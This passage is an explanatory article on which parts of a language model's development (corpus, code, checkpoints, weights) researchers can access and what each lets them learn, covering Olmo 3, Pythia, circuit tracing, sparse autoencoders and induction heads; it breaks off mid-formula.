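# Research access to training data and code for understanding language models

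## What goes into making a language model, and which parts can be released?

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its weights are the numbers that determine its output for any input. A developer starts with random weights and runs a training program that adjusts them, a little at a time, over a very large body of text called the training corpus. Most models that the public can download come as finished weights, without the corpus or the training program. How much this limits researchers depends on what a training run consists of and what it produces.

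### From web pages to a training corpus

Olmo 3, a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in November 2025, is a convenient example because its developers published figures for every stage. They started from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, which together held 252.6 billion documents (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Simple rules removed spam, adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, repetitive pages and anything not in English, which together made up 84.6% of the documents. The team then deleted exact copies, near-copies, and passages such as page headers that recur across documents. This left about 9.7 billion documents, fewer than 4 in every 100 of the original set.

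This stage leaves a raw corpus, a filtered corpus and the filtering code. The code matters because researchers can't reliably work out from the filtered corpus how its text was chosen. Olmo 3 scored each web page for quality with a small classifier, using chat transcripts, instruction data and answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations as examples of good text. "High quality" therefore meant, in practice, resembling a helpful answer. Anyone who suspects that such a classifier strips out a dialect also needs the raw pages.

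Developers next decide how much of each kind of text to include, a step called mixing. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Olmo 3's cleaned pool held 9.3 trillion tokens, from which the team drew a pretraining mix of 5.9 trillion. Web pages make up 76% of the mix, academic PDFs 14% and computer code 7%. To choose these shares, the team trained many tiny models of 30 million weights each on different proportions, fitted a regression to predict test scores from the proportions, and picked the mix with the best predicted score. It also repeated the best web pages up to seven times and dropped the worst.

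A tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with a number from a fixed vocabulary. A loading program packs the numbers into sequences of equal length and shuffles them. A researcher who has the resulting order can tell exactly which text a model had processed at any point in training. The shuffle depends on a random seed, the starting value for the computer's random-number generator, and seeds can change results noticeably. Ettinger and colleagues ran one late stage of their larger model's training twice, with different seeds, and the two versions scored 66.8 and 65.4 on the same set of mathematics tests.

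### The training run

Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token. At each step the program takes a batch of sequences and computes the loss. For a sequence of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and weights $\theta$,

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is zero if all those probabilities were 1, and it grows as they shrink. The program works out how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and an algorithm called the optimizer nudges every weight in the direction that lowers it.

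The training code and its settings, such as the batch size and the size of the nudges, specify this procedure. The run produces logs of the loss at each step, checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at particular moments during training) and the optimizer state. Common optimizers keep two running averages for every weight, which summarise recent changes and affect the next one. A researcher can resume training from a checkpoint without this state, but the resumed run will not follow the original exactly.

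A short stage of training on selected data, called midtraining, now usually follows pretraining. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the total. About a fifth of those tokens were machine-generated mathematics, and another fifth were code. Despite its small size, this stage raised the 7-billion-weight model's results on the developers' own composite scores from 23.5 to 59.8 in mathematics and from 19.8 to 31.9 in code. Someone with the whole pretraining corpus but not the midtraining data would therefore lack much of the text behind that model's mathematical ability. The developers then trained on long documents for another 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the model, which raised the amount of text each model can process at once from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens.

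Post-training covers the later stages that shape a pretrained model's behaviour with examples, preferences or rewards. Olmo 3 Think, the version that writes out its reasoning before answering, went through three of them:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model to imitate good answers, here about 2.3 million of them.
- **Preference tuning** uses preference data, pairs of answers to the same prompt with one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. The team built up to 200,000 pairs by taking the "better" answer from a large model and the "worse" from a much smaller one.
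- **Reinforcement learning** has the model attempt about 105,000 prompts and rewards answers that pass a check, such as a test of whether the code runs correctly.

Each stage has its own dataset and checkpoint, and outsiders use the checkpoints separately. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a paper on post-training models to answer in the user's own variety of a language, uses the successive post-training checkpoints of several Ai2 models, which anyone can download for free without applying for access.

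### Three kinds of release

Outsiders can use a closed model only through an interface that returns text. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download and run, but its developer keeps the training data private. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, training code and usually intermediate checkpoints. The table shows what each kind of release normally contains.

| Item | Stage that produces it | Closed | Open-weight | Fully open |
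|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw corpus | Collection | No | No | Sometimes |
| Filtered corpus | Filtering and mixing | No | No | Yes |
| Filtering and mixing code | Filtering and mixing | No | No | Usually |
| Tokenizer | Tokenising | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| Order of the data | Loading | No | No | Usually |
| Random seed | Loading and training | No | No | Varies |
| Training code and settings | All training stages | No | Some settings | Yes |
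| Intermediate checkpoints | All training stages | No | Rarely | Usually |
| Optimizer state | All training stages | No | Rarely | Varies |
| Training logs | All training stages | No | Rarely | Often |
| Post-training examples and preference data | Post-training | No | Rarely | Yes, where the model had post-training |
| Final weights | End of training | No | Yes | Yes |

Some releases fit more than one column. Ai2's Tülu 3, for instance, adds documented post-training to Meta's Llama 3.1, whose pretraining data is private.

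Two fully open releases recur in the research, and they serve different purposes. EleutherAI, a research group, built Pythia as a tool for experiments. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights. The group trained one model of each size on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and another on a copy of the Pile with near-duplicates removed. Every model processed about 300 billion tokens, in the same order as the other models trained on its corpus. The group saved 154 checkpoints per model, ten of them within the first 512 steps, when change is fastest. It kept the design constant across sizes, even where it expected this to hurt performance, so that a difference between two models would be easier to attribute to size alone.

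Pythia also comes with a script that reconstructs the batch used at each training step. This helps because models trained on the standard version of the Pile, which has 334 billion tokens, did not see all of it. A researcher who only searched the public dataset could attribute a model's behavior to a document it was never trained on. The deduplicated version has 207 billion tokens, and the models trained on it went through it about one and a half times.

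Olmo 3 is closer to a modern product. Ai2 trained models with 7 and 32 billion weights on about 6 trillion tokens each, some twenty times as many as Pythia, and made versions for reasoning, chat and experiments with reinforcement learning. It released the data for every stage, including the larger pools of source text from which it drew the training mixes (9 trillion tokens for pretraining and 2 trillion for midtraining) and small samples for groups with less computing power. It also released the intermediate checkpoints, the logs, and the code for data processing, training and testing. In December 2025 Ai2 added Olmo 3.1, which, according to its *Olmo 3* announcement, continued the reinforcement learning of the 32-billion-weight reasoning model for another 21 days.

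Even here, the released data differs slightly from what the model saw in training. Ettinger and colleagues describe the published training mixes as reconstructions of what the runs sampled. The mixes contain all the tokens used, but they count a document if even one of its tokens reached the model. This hardly matters for most questions, but it might for a claim about one particular document.

### The dispute over the word "open"

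Many developers call a model "open source" when they have released only the weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. It requires the weights, the complete code for processing data and for training, and "data information", which is a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system". The definition does not require the data itself, but the description must cover all of it, including any that the developer cannot share, and must list where to get whatever is public or for sale. The definition mentions intermediate checkpoints and the optimizer state only as examples of what a developer might include with the weights.

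The legal argument for not requiring developers to release training data is that a right to train on a text often doesn't include a right to republish it. All Things Open, defending the definition, points out that European copyright exceptions allow training on protected works but not redistributing them, and privacy law raises the same problem for medical records. A rule requiring release would confine open-source AI to what the Open Source Initiative regards as a tiny niche. The Initiative's other argument, in *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, is that training data is important for studying a model but is not necessarily what practitioners use to modify one. The same document says that developers must share any data they can legally reshare, which is stricter than the definition's own wording.

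Critics reply that a system without its data cannot count as open source. ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is “flawed”, experts say* quotes Zaitsev, who objects in particular to the categories of data that users must pay for or can only read about. Techzine's *Open-source definition of AI is here, but data remains point of discussion* cites other critics, who argue that withholding data damages reproducibility, transparency and security.

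The main disagreement seems to be over whether "open" should guarantee the ability to modify a model or the ability to study it. A good description of the data may be enough for someone building a similar system, but it won't help someone find out whether a particular exam question was in the corpus. The definition also lists studying how a system works among the freedoms it protects. For research, then, the critics seem right about what is necessary, even if the Initiative is right about what the law allows. So far the disagreement has affected verdicts on individual models less than one might expect. When volunteers tested the definition on real models, Pythia and the first OLMo passed and Meta's Llama 2 did not, though the Initiative says these results are not certifications.

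*The Model Openness Framework (2024)* classifies releases on two measures instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. Completeness is how many components of the development process are available, and openness concerns the terms on which others may use them. It argues that without a common standard for what a release contains, others struggle to verify claims about a model or build on the work. Grading by component suits research better than a single label because different questions require different items. Studying how an ability develops requires checkpoints, for example, while tracing a quotation to its source requires the corpus. The two approaches are largely compatible, and the Initiative drew on the framework for the checklist that accompanied a draft of its definition.

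### Terms for what happens inside a model

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour by the computations inside it. The numbers a model computes on the way from input to output are called *activations*. They change with every input, while weights stay fixed once training ends. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token has a list of activations, often several thousand long. Each layer computes something from these lists and adds the result to them.

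A *feature* is a property of the input that the activations represent in some recognisable way, such as the text being in French or a bracket still being open. A feature often corresponds to a direction, meaning that a particular weighted sum of the activations is large when the property is present and small when it is absent. Models appear to represent more features than there are activations in the list, so a single activation tends to respond to several unrelated features, and looking at activations one by one is usually confusing.

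A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network trained to split this activity into parts that people can interpret. In its standard form it turns a list of activations $x$ into a much longer list $f$, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild the original from it:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d.$$

Here $W_e$, $W_d$, $b_e$ and $b_d$ are the autoencoder's own weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$, where the first term penalises a poor copy, the second penalises large or numerous entries in $f$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Researchers then look at which texts make a given entry of $f$ large, guess what the entry represents, and name it accordingly, for example "legal language".

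A *circuit* is a set of connected model components that together carry out an identifiable computation. A well-known circuit lets a model continue a repeated phrase. One component marks each token with the token before it, and a component in a later layer uses those marks to find the previous occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. To test a proposed circuit, researchers switch off its parts or replace their activations with values from another input, and check whether the behaviour changes as predicted. All of these methods need the weights and some text to run through the model, but none strictly needs the training corpus, though the features that a sparse autoencoder finds depend partly on the text it is trained on.

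## How much can be learned from the weights alone?

A language model's weights determine how it responds to an input. Anyone who has the weights, the tokenizer and a short program that runs the network can compute the model's response to any input. If a model can add two numbers or recall a capital city, the weights contain the computation that does it, and deleting the training corpus afterwards would not change that computation. On this view, someone who wants to know how a model works needs the model itself rather than its training data.

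### What a researcher can do with weights

The simplest gain from having the weights is the exact probability of every possible next token, whereas a chat interface returns only the generated text. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a story about a camper who forgot her pillow and filled an old sweater with something instead. A researcher testing for physical common sense wants to know whether the model gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water", even if neither is the most likely word. Asking a chatbot which word fits better is a different test, because it also measures skill at answering questions about language.

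Researchers who have the weights can also read the model's activations. A common method is probing, in which they train a small classifier to predict a property of the input, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, from the activations at one layer. If the classifier works on new sentences, the information is present at that layer. The model may not use that information, so researchers then change the activations and check whether the output changes.

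Researchers who have a model's weights can also fine-tune it, or train it further on new examples. This can often show whether a model that refuses to help with something dangerous lacks the knowledge or has only learned to refuse. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) list several studies in which fine-tuning brought out harmful abilities in models that had seemed relatively safe. They credit the release of DeepSeek R1's weights with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the strongest of its time. But they also report that access to weights has not settled how well developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. Studies disagree, and their results are hard to compare because developers often don't report how much they filtered.

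### Tracing a circuit in Llama

Circuit tracing shows how much researchers can learn from weights alone. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They wanted to know whether the model reaches "Austin" in two steps, first from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital.

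They worked with neurons, the individual activations inside the part of each layer that processes one token at a time. For each neuron $v$ they computed a score,

$$\text{score}(v) = v(x)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v},$$

where $v(x)$ is the neuron's activation on the input $x$ and $m$ is the sum of the model's raw scores for its five likeliest next tokens. The derivative measures how much $m$ would change if the neuron's activation changed slightly, and the team calculated it on a simplified copy of the network that behaves identically on that one input. They kept the neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of $m$, which left 257. From these they picked out 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed meaningful, and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

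To test the groups, they multiplied each one's activations by a constant and ran the model again. Scaling any group except "state" changed the model's top answer in the way the group's label suggested. For instance, when they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model named the capital of a different state. Adjusting a single neuron from the "say a capital" group switched the top answer from the capital to the name of the state in most of a set of 50 such questions.

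Anthropic's researchers had earlier found much the same steps in one of the company's own Claude models, which outsiders could not inspect. Arora and colleagues needed only Llama's downloadable weights, not its private pretraining corpus. Their result is good evidence that the model identifies Texas as an intermediate step before answering Austin. It is weaker evidence that the six groups are the whole mechanism, since the team chose 23 of the 257 neurons by hand. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

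They also checked circuits more formally on a grammar task, in which the model has to prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". The test replaces every neuron outside the circuit with its average activation and measures how much of the preference survives:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is the average gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb. $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with only the circuit working normally, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every neuron's activation replaced by its average. A value of 1 means that the circuit accounts for the whole preference, and a circuit of about 200 neurons came close to 1.

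### Which questions each kind of access supports

Michaelov and colleagues give the most systematic account of what researchers can infer from closed and open-weight models. They group the obstacles into three problems.

A closed model can change without notice under the same name. On one test of recognising prime numbers, the June 2023 releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed in accuracy from the March releases by as much as 60%. Providers also retire old models, so nobody outside OpenAI can now repeat the GPT-3.5 half of that comparison. Downloaded weights stay the same, but Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to record their hardware and software too, because these can affect the output.

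A researcher who has the weights can run the language model by itself. A closed product usually includes more than the model. It may add hidden instructions to the user's prompt, search the web, call a calculator or filter the answer, so an outsider can't tell which part produced a good result.

The information restriction problem is that users see only the text a model produces. A doctor using a model for diagnosis would want to know how confident it is, and most ways of estimating confidence need the model's output probabilities. The model can write "90% sure" when asked, but that figure may not match the probability it computed.

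The table gives their verdict for each research goal.

| Research goal | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Producing solutions that people can verify | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluating one model | In principle, if someone solves versioning | Yes |
| Comparing models | In principle, if someone solves versioning and credit assignment | Yes |
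| Explaining behaviour from outputs | In principle, if someone solves all three problems | Yes |
| Explaining behaviour from internal computations | No | Sometimes; it may also take data or training code |

The "No" in the last row applies to outsiders, since a developer's own staff can study a closed model's internals. Outsiders who lack the computers to run an open-weight model can still study its internals by using shared services that give access to its activations. Michaelov and colleagues also think closed models are the right choice for some research, such as studying how the products people use affect them.

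The column of "Yes" entries for open-weight models seems to slightly overstate what can be learned from the weights alone. The paper warns that a test score can mislead when the test questions were in the training data, and the weights don't reveal whether they were. It also counts attributing a behaviour to the training data as a form of interpretability, and says that this often requires the data, checkpoints or gradients (the directions in which particular examples pushed the weights). An open-weight model is therefore enough for measuring what a model does, but often not for explaining why it came to do it.

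### One network, many explanations

Even for questions about the finished model, the evidence can allow answers other than the one a method gives. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

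They tried the possible circuits in this network and kept the 85 that gave every correct answer when run on their own. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that agreed with the activations. They found an average of 536 readings per circuit, or more than 45,000 explanations in all. They also started from two different algorithms for XOR and searched the network for neurons whose activations matched the intermediate steps. A match counted only if changing a step in the algorithm had the same effect on the output as changing the matching neurons. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, in a total of 159 places.

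The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

Having the training data did not solve this problem. The researchers had generated it themselves, from the four possible pairs of 0s and 1s with some random noise. Training a network to compute several functions at once did reduce the number of explanations, up to a point, perhaps because the network then had fewer spare neurons. But that is a change to how the network is trained, and knowing the data afterwards does not have the same effect.

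It is uncertain how much of this carries over to language models. XOR has only four cases, so a wrong explanation can easily fit them all, whereas a language model has to handle vastly more. But researchers usually test a circuit on one narrow task. Arora and colleagues, for example, checked each of their grammar circuits on 40 held-out pairs of sentences. Méloux and colleagues also tried a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They suggest that researchers might accept several explanations as long as each one predicts the model's behaviour and lets people control it. This seems reasonable if the goal is to steer a model, but less satisfying if the goal is to know whether the model is reasoning or using a shortcut, because the rival explanations can differ on that point.

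### Features that may not come from the model

Sparse autoencoders raise a different worry, that a method can produce sensible-looking results on any model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models of several sizes and on copies with random weights, which had learned nothing. They scored the features in the usual automated way. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature from the texts that activated it most, then used the explanation to judge which tokens in new excerpts had been correctly marked as activating the feature.

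In many settings the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. The gap was wider in the smallest models than in the larger ones. A control that replaced every token with fresh noise scored near chance, so high scores were not automatic. Heap and colleagues suggest that text is already highly structured, since any given word or topic appears only occasionally, and that a random network preserves or even sharpens this structure. An autoencoder can then recover a feature that identifies the word *bank* from an untrained network.

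Trained and random models did differ on one measurement. In trained models, features from later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented something more abstract than a word. In random models, features at every depth mostly responded to only one or a few tokens. Trained models do seem to have features worth finding, but a high average interpretability score is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found them.

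The remedy here is a comparison with a random network, which again requires no training data. Anyone with the weights can make such a network by replacing each weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Pythia's release also includes the starting weights from before training, but these resembled the trained model less on the standard measures than the randomized copies did.

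The features an autoencoder finds also depend on the text used to train it. If that text contains no legal documents, nothing in its training will lead it to develop a feature for legal language, even if the model has one. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders can learn to reconstruct activations well from much less text than researchers commonly use, but that the features become more reproducible as the amount of text grows. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that another run would find the same features.

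Access to the model's own corpus would help with part of this, because a researcher could sample text in the proportions the model learned from instead of guessing what a representative sample looks like. *FaithfulSAE* (2025), which aims to capture a model's features without an external dataset, may offer a way around needing the corpus. But the features also depend on the random seed, whatever text is used. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) kept the model and the text fixed and changed only the seed. In one autoencoder with 131,000 features, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. An older design was more stable. They conclude that the features are a useful way of dividing up a model's activity, but should not be read as a complete list of what the model uses.

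Arora and colleagues avoided some of these difficulties by tracing neurons, which are part of the model and don't depend on anyone's choice of text or seed. Their grammar circuits were about as small as those built from autoencoder features. The researchers still relied on text to work out what each neuron responds to.

### Why does a model get 18 + 24 right?

Suppose a chatbot answers "42" when asked for 18 + 24, and a researcher wants to know why. How much the researcher can learn depends on what they have access to.

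With text output only, the researcher can try thousands of other sums and look for a pattern in the errors. Mistakes that cluster where a digit has to be carried are a clue about the method. But the product may have passed the question to a calculator, in which case the language model did no arithmetic. Asking the chatbot how it got the answer doesn't settle the matter, because its explanation is also generated text and may not describe the method used.

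With weights, the researcher can rule out the calculator and examine the model's internal computation. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which extends the Dallas study by automating the grouping and labelling of neurons, does this for the same Llama model. The team traced circuits for 10,000 two-digit additions and sorted the neurons into 256 groups. On 18 + 24, one active group responds to sums near 40 or 140, and another to even sums. Removing a group that tracks even sums raised the probabilities of the wrong answers 41 and 43 from almost zero to 2.8% and 1.5%. But no single group was decisive, since "42" remained the top answer, with a probability of at least 70%, whenever the team removed or doubled one group in the circuit.

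Most likely, the model combines many rough clues about the answer, and losing one of them is not enough to make it fail. Other researchers describe arithmetic differently. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) finds separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds digits in a range of models, and cites work on Claude 3.5 Haiku that found one pathway for the rough size of the answer and another for its last digit. These accounts may all be true, of different models or even of the same one, but the results of Méloux and colleagues are a reason not to treat any of them as the only possible explanation. The weights also don't show how the model came to have the ability. Small sums are common on the web, and a model could have seen every two-digit addition many times, so even a perfect score on all 10,000 wouldn't show that it can add pairs it has never seen.

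Checkpoints would also let the researcher study when the model learns addition. Meta has not published Llama's, so the researcher would have to switch to a model such as Olmo 3 and test each saved copy on the same sums. This could show whether neurons for even sums appear before the model starts answering correctly, at the same time, or later. It could also show whether addition improved during midtraining, when Olmo 3's mathematics scores rose sharply. It would not identify the text responsible, because the model trains on a great deal of text between checkpoints.

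With the data and code, the researcher can search the corpus for "18 + 24" in every form, including words and tables. If the sum never appears, the model can't have memorised it from there. If it does appear, the model might have memorised it or worked it out anyway. To find out, the researcher can remove every copy and retrain a small model with nothing else changed. If the new model still answers "42", it didn't need to see that sum to learn it. To explain how the new model arrives at the answer, the researcher would still have to trace the circuit in its weights.

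## What do saved checkpoints show about how a model's mechanisms form?

Tracing the circuit behind an answer such as "42" explains how a finished model computes it, but not how the circuit came to be there. Pretraining changes the weights at every step, and each change adds to the ones before. If $\theta_0$ stands for the random starting weights and $\Delta_t$ for the change at step $t$, the finished weights are

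$$\theta_T = \theta_0 + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \dots + \Delta_T.$$

Many different training histories could produce the same final weights $\theta_T$, so someone who downloads only those weights can't tell whether one part of a circuit formed before another, or whether the model once used a different mechanism and later lost it.

Researchers can use saved checkpoints to reconstruct part of how a model's mechanisms formed. They measure the same thing at every checkpoint, such as accuracy on a task or the strength of one component, and plot it against the number of tokens the model has trained on. If two curves rise together, what they measure may be connected. If an ability appears well before a component does, that component can't be what first made the ability possible.

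### Induction heads

The best-known example is a circuit of two *attention heads* that continues a repeated phrase. Attention heads are the components of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The head in the earlier layer marks each token with the token before it. When a story that has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" reaches "Mrs" again, the later head, called the *induction head*, uses these marks to find the token that followed "Mrs" and raises the probability of "Dursley". The same rule works for any pair of tokens, even a pair that never occurred in the training corpus.

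Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined these heads by their behaviour on a sequence of random tokens that repeats. Knowledge of language is no help on such a sequence. An induction head must do two things there:

- **Prefix matching:** it directs its attention to the token that followed the current one last time.
- **Copying:** its output raises the model's score for that token.

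Later researchers have sometimes used only prefix matching. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) defends this choice by citing an earlier finding. When researchers removed heads one by one, starting with the weakest copiers, the model's total capacity for copying began to fall with the first removals. This suggests that nearly all heads copy a little and that copying doesn't clearly distinguish induction heads from other heads.

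Olsson and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, wanted to know whether induction heads explain *in-context learning*, by which they meant that a model predicts later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. If $L_i$ is the average loss on the $i$-th token, their measure amounts to

$$\text{gain from context} = L_{50} - L_{500}.$$

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tracked 34 transformers through training and measured how much they gained from context, as the drop in loss between token 50 and token 500. Early in training, the gain was below 0.15 nats (units of loss using the natural logarithm). Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens it jumped to roughly 0.4 nats, then stayed there. A gain of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token about one and a half times the probability, on a geometric average, at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed during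 the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump there. Models with a single layer can't form induction heads, which need at least two layers, and they never gained much from context.

The team also looked at how predictions changed on the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book. During the window, models got better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times, and worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. Induction heads would produce both changes.

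Timing alone can't show that the heads caused the gain, so Olsson and colleagues intervened in two ways. An attention head finds earlier tokens by means of a list of numbers called a key, one for each token. The team altered the architecture so that a head could blend each token's key with that of the token before it:

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha)\bigr)\,k_{j-1},$$

where training sets the number $\alpha$ separately for each head and $\sigma$ squeezes it to between 0 and 1. A single layer could now do what had required two. One-layer models duly began to learn from context, and deeper models did so earlier than before. The other intervention was to remove heads from trained models. In small models built only from attention layers, almost all of the gain from context disappeared with the induction heads.

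The case is strong for small models, but the evidence for large ones is mostly correlational, as the team acknowledged. They ran no removal experiments on their full-scale models. They also had only about 15 checkpoints for each, so two changes could easily seem to coincide. Both changes might also have a common cause, such as the model first learning to pass information from one layer to the next. A gain that stays at 0.4 nats could still come from different mechanisms later in training.

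### How many Pythia checkpoints fall inside the window?

Anthropic's models were private, but anyone can look for the same change in Pythia. EleutherAI saved each Pythia model before training, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. Each step used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens in all. The window therefore runs from

$$\frac{2.5 \times 10^9}{2{,}097{,}152} \approx \text{step } 1{,}192 \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{5 \times 10^9}{2{,}097{,}152} \approx \text{step } 2{,}384.$$

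Only one of the 154 checkpoints, step 2,000, lies in that range. It comes after 4.2 billion tokens, and the checkpoints on either side come after 2.1 and 6.3 billion. A researcher can therefore see the model before and after the change, but only once during it. If the early-layer head formed at step 1,300 and the induction head at step 1,700, both would first be visible at step 2,000, and the researcher couldn't tell which formed first.

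Most other public releases are no better for this purpose. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) surveyed several of them in *Learning to Read Out* before choosing models for their study. The table below is based on the assumption that the change happens after the same number of tokens in every model.

| Models | Early checkpoints | Checkpoints between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Eleven up to step 512, then one every 2.1 billion tokens | 1 |
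| OLMo 2 1B (early-training release) | One every 2.1 billion tokens | 1 |
| TinyLlama | First one at 10 billion tokens | 0 |
| SmolLM3 | One every 94 billion tokens | 0 |

A developer can partly fill a gap in its early checkpoints by rerunning the start of training, as Ai2 did for OLMo 2. After the original training, Ai2 started again from the same initial weights and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps up to step 37,000. It released these checkpoints as *OLMo-2-0425-1B-early-training*. Because large training runs are not fully deterministic, the checkpoints closely approximate the official model's early training but do not reproduce it exactly.

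Researchers also lose detail when they analyze only some of the available checkpoints to save computing time. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 27 of Pythia's checkpoints, with none between steps 1,000 and 3,000, so it skips the period when induction heads form. That may not matter for its questions about language, but researchers couldn't use the same selection to study that process.

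### Following circuits through training

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied whole circuits rather than a single type of component such as induction heads. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, they followed the circuits for four tasks, chosen to be simple enough for small models, through all 154 checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. They also measured how well models of up to 12 billion weights did the tasks.

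| Task | Example prompt | What the model should favour |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary" over "John" |
| Pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he" over "she" |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | Numbers above 32 |
| Verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are" over "is" |

To find a circuit, the team paired each prompt with an altered one that called for a different answer, such as a version in which Mary gives the drink. For each connection between components, they estimated how much the result would change if that connection carried activations from the altered prompt instead. They then searched sets of up to 5% of the model's connections for the smallest set that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

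Models of very different sizes learned each task after training on a similar number of tokens. Beyond a certain size, extra weights did not speed up learning. On the indirect-object task, models with between 410 million and 2.8 billion weights learned fastest, while the models with 6.9 billion and 12 billion weights learned about as fast as the one with 160 million.

The components followed a similar timetable. In most models, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens, which fits the earlier result from Anthropic, and the greater-than ability followed immediately. *Name-mover heads*, which copy the correct name into the answer, emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in performance on the indirect-object task. Tigges and colleagues suggest that how quickly such heads can form may limit how fast even a large model learns.

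This match may look closer than it is because, at each checkpoint, the team added up scores only for heads in the circuit at that time. They acknowledge that circuits found before a model can do a task are generally not meaningful, so the sum might leave out a head that formed long before the ability did.

Checkpoints from later in training show changes that the final weights alone could not reveal. *Successor heads* respond to items in a sequence, such as "Thursday", and raise the score of the next one. They appear early and support the greater-than task, but their characteristic behaviour later weakens while performance stays high. On the indirect-object task, different heads do the same job at different times, while the overall algorithm stays the same. A researcher who examined only the final model would describe the algorithm correctly but could easily misidentify the heads that first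 implemented it.

Tigges and colleagues conclude that circuits found in small, finished models can inform work on larger models and on models that train for longer. That seems fair for these four tasks. They hope to see it confirmed for more complex circuits, and an ability that only large models acquire may not follow the same timetable.

### Would another run go the same way?

Checkpoints from one run show only how mechanisms formed in that run. A different random seed changes the starting weights and how the text is grouped into batches, so mechanisms might form in a different order. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) tested how much the seed matters by training nine more versions of each of five small Pythia models, with 14 million to 410 million weights. The 45 new runs produced about 7,000 checkpoints, all public.

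The broad timetable was stable across seeds and model sizes. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests began to improve at around step 1,000. Probes for grammar and meaning, trained on the models' activations, also began to improve then and gained rapidly until about step 10,000. Between steps 100 and 1,000, the models started to match pronouns such as "himself" and "herself" to the gender of the person they refer to, and shifted suddenly towards words for men.

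For each model size and test, the team marked any run whose final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average. Only the 410-million-weight models with seeds 3 and 4 met this criterion, and they were also the only runs with sudden spikes in the loss. Someone who had trained a single 410-million-weight model with seed 3 could not have known that it was unusual.

Similar averages can hide different answers, so van der Wal and colleagues also compared runs question by question. They used Cohen's kappa,

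$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

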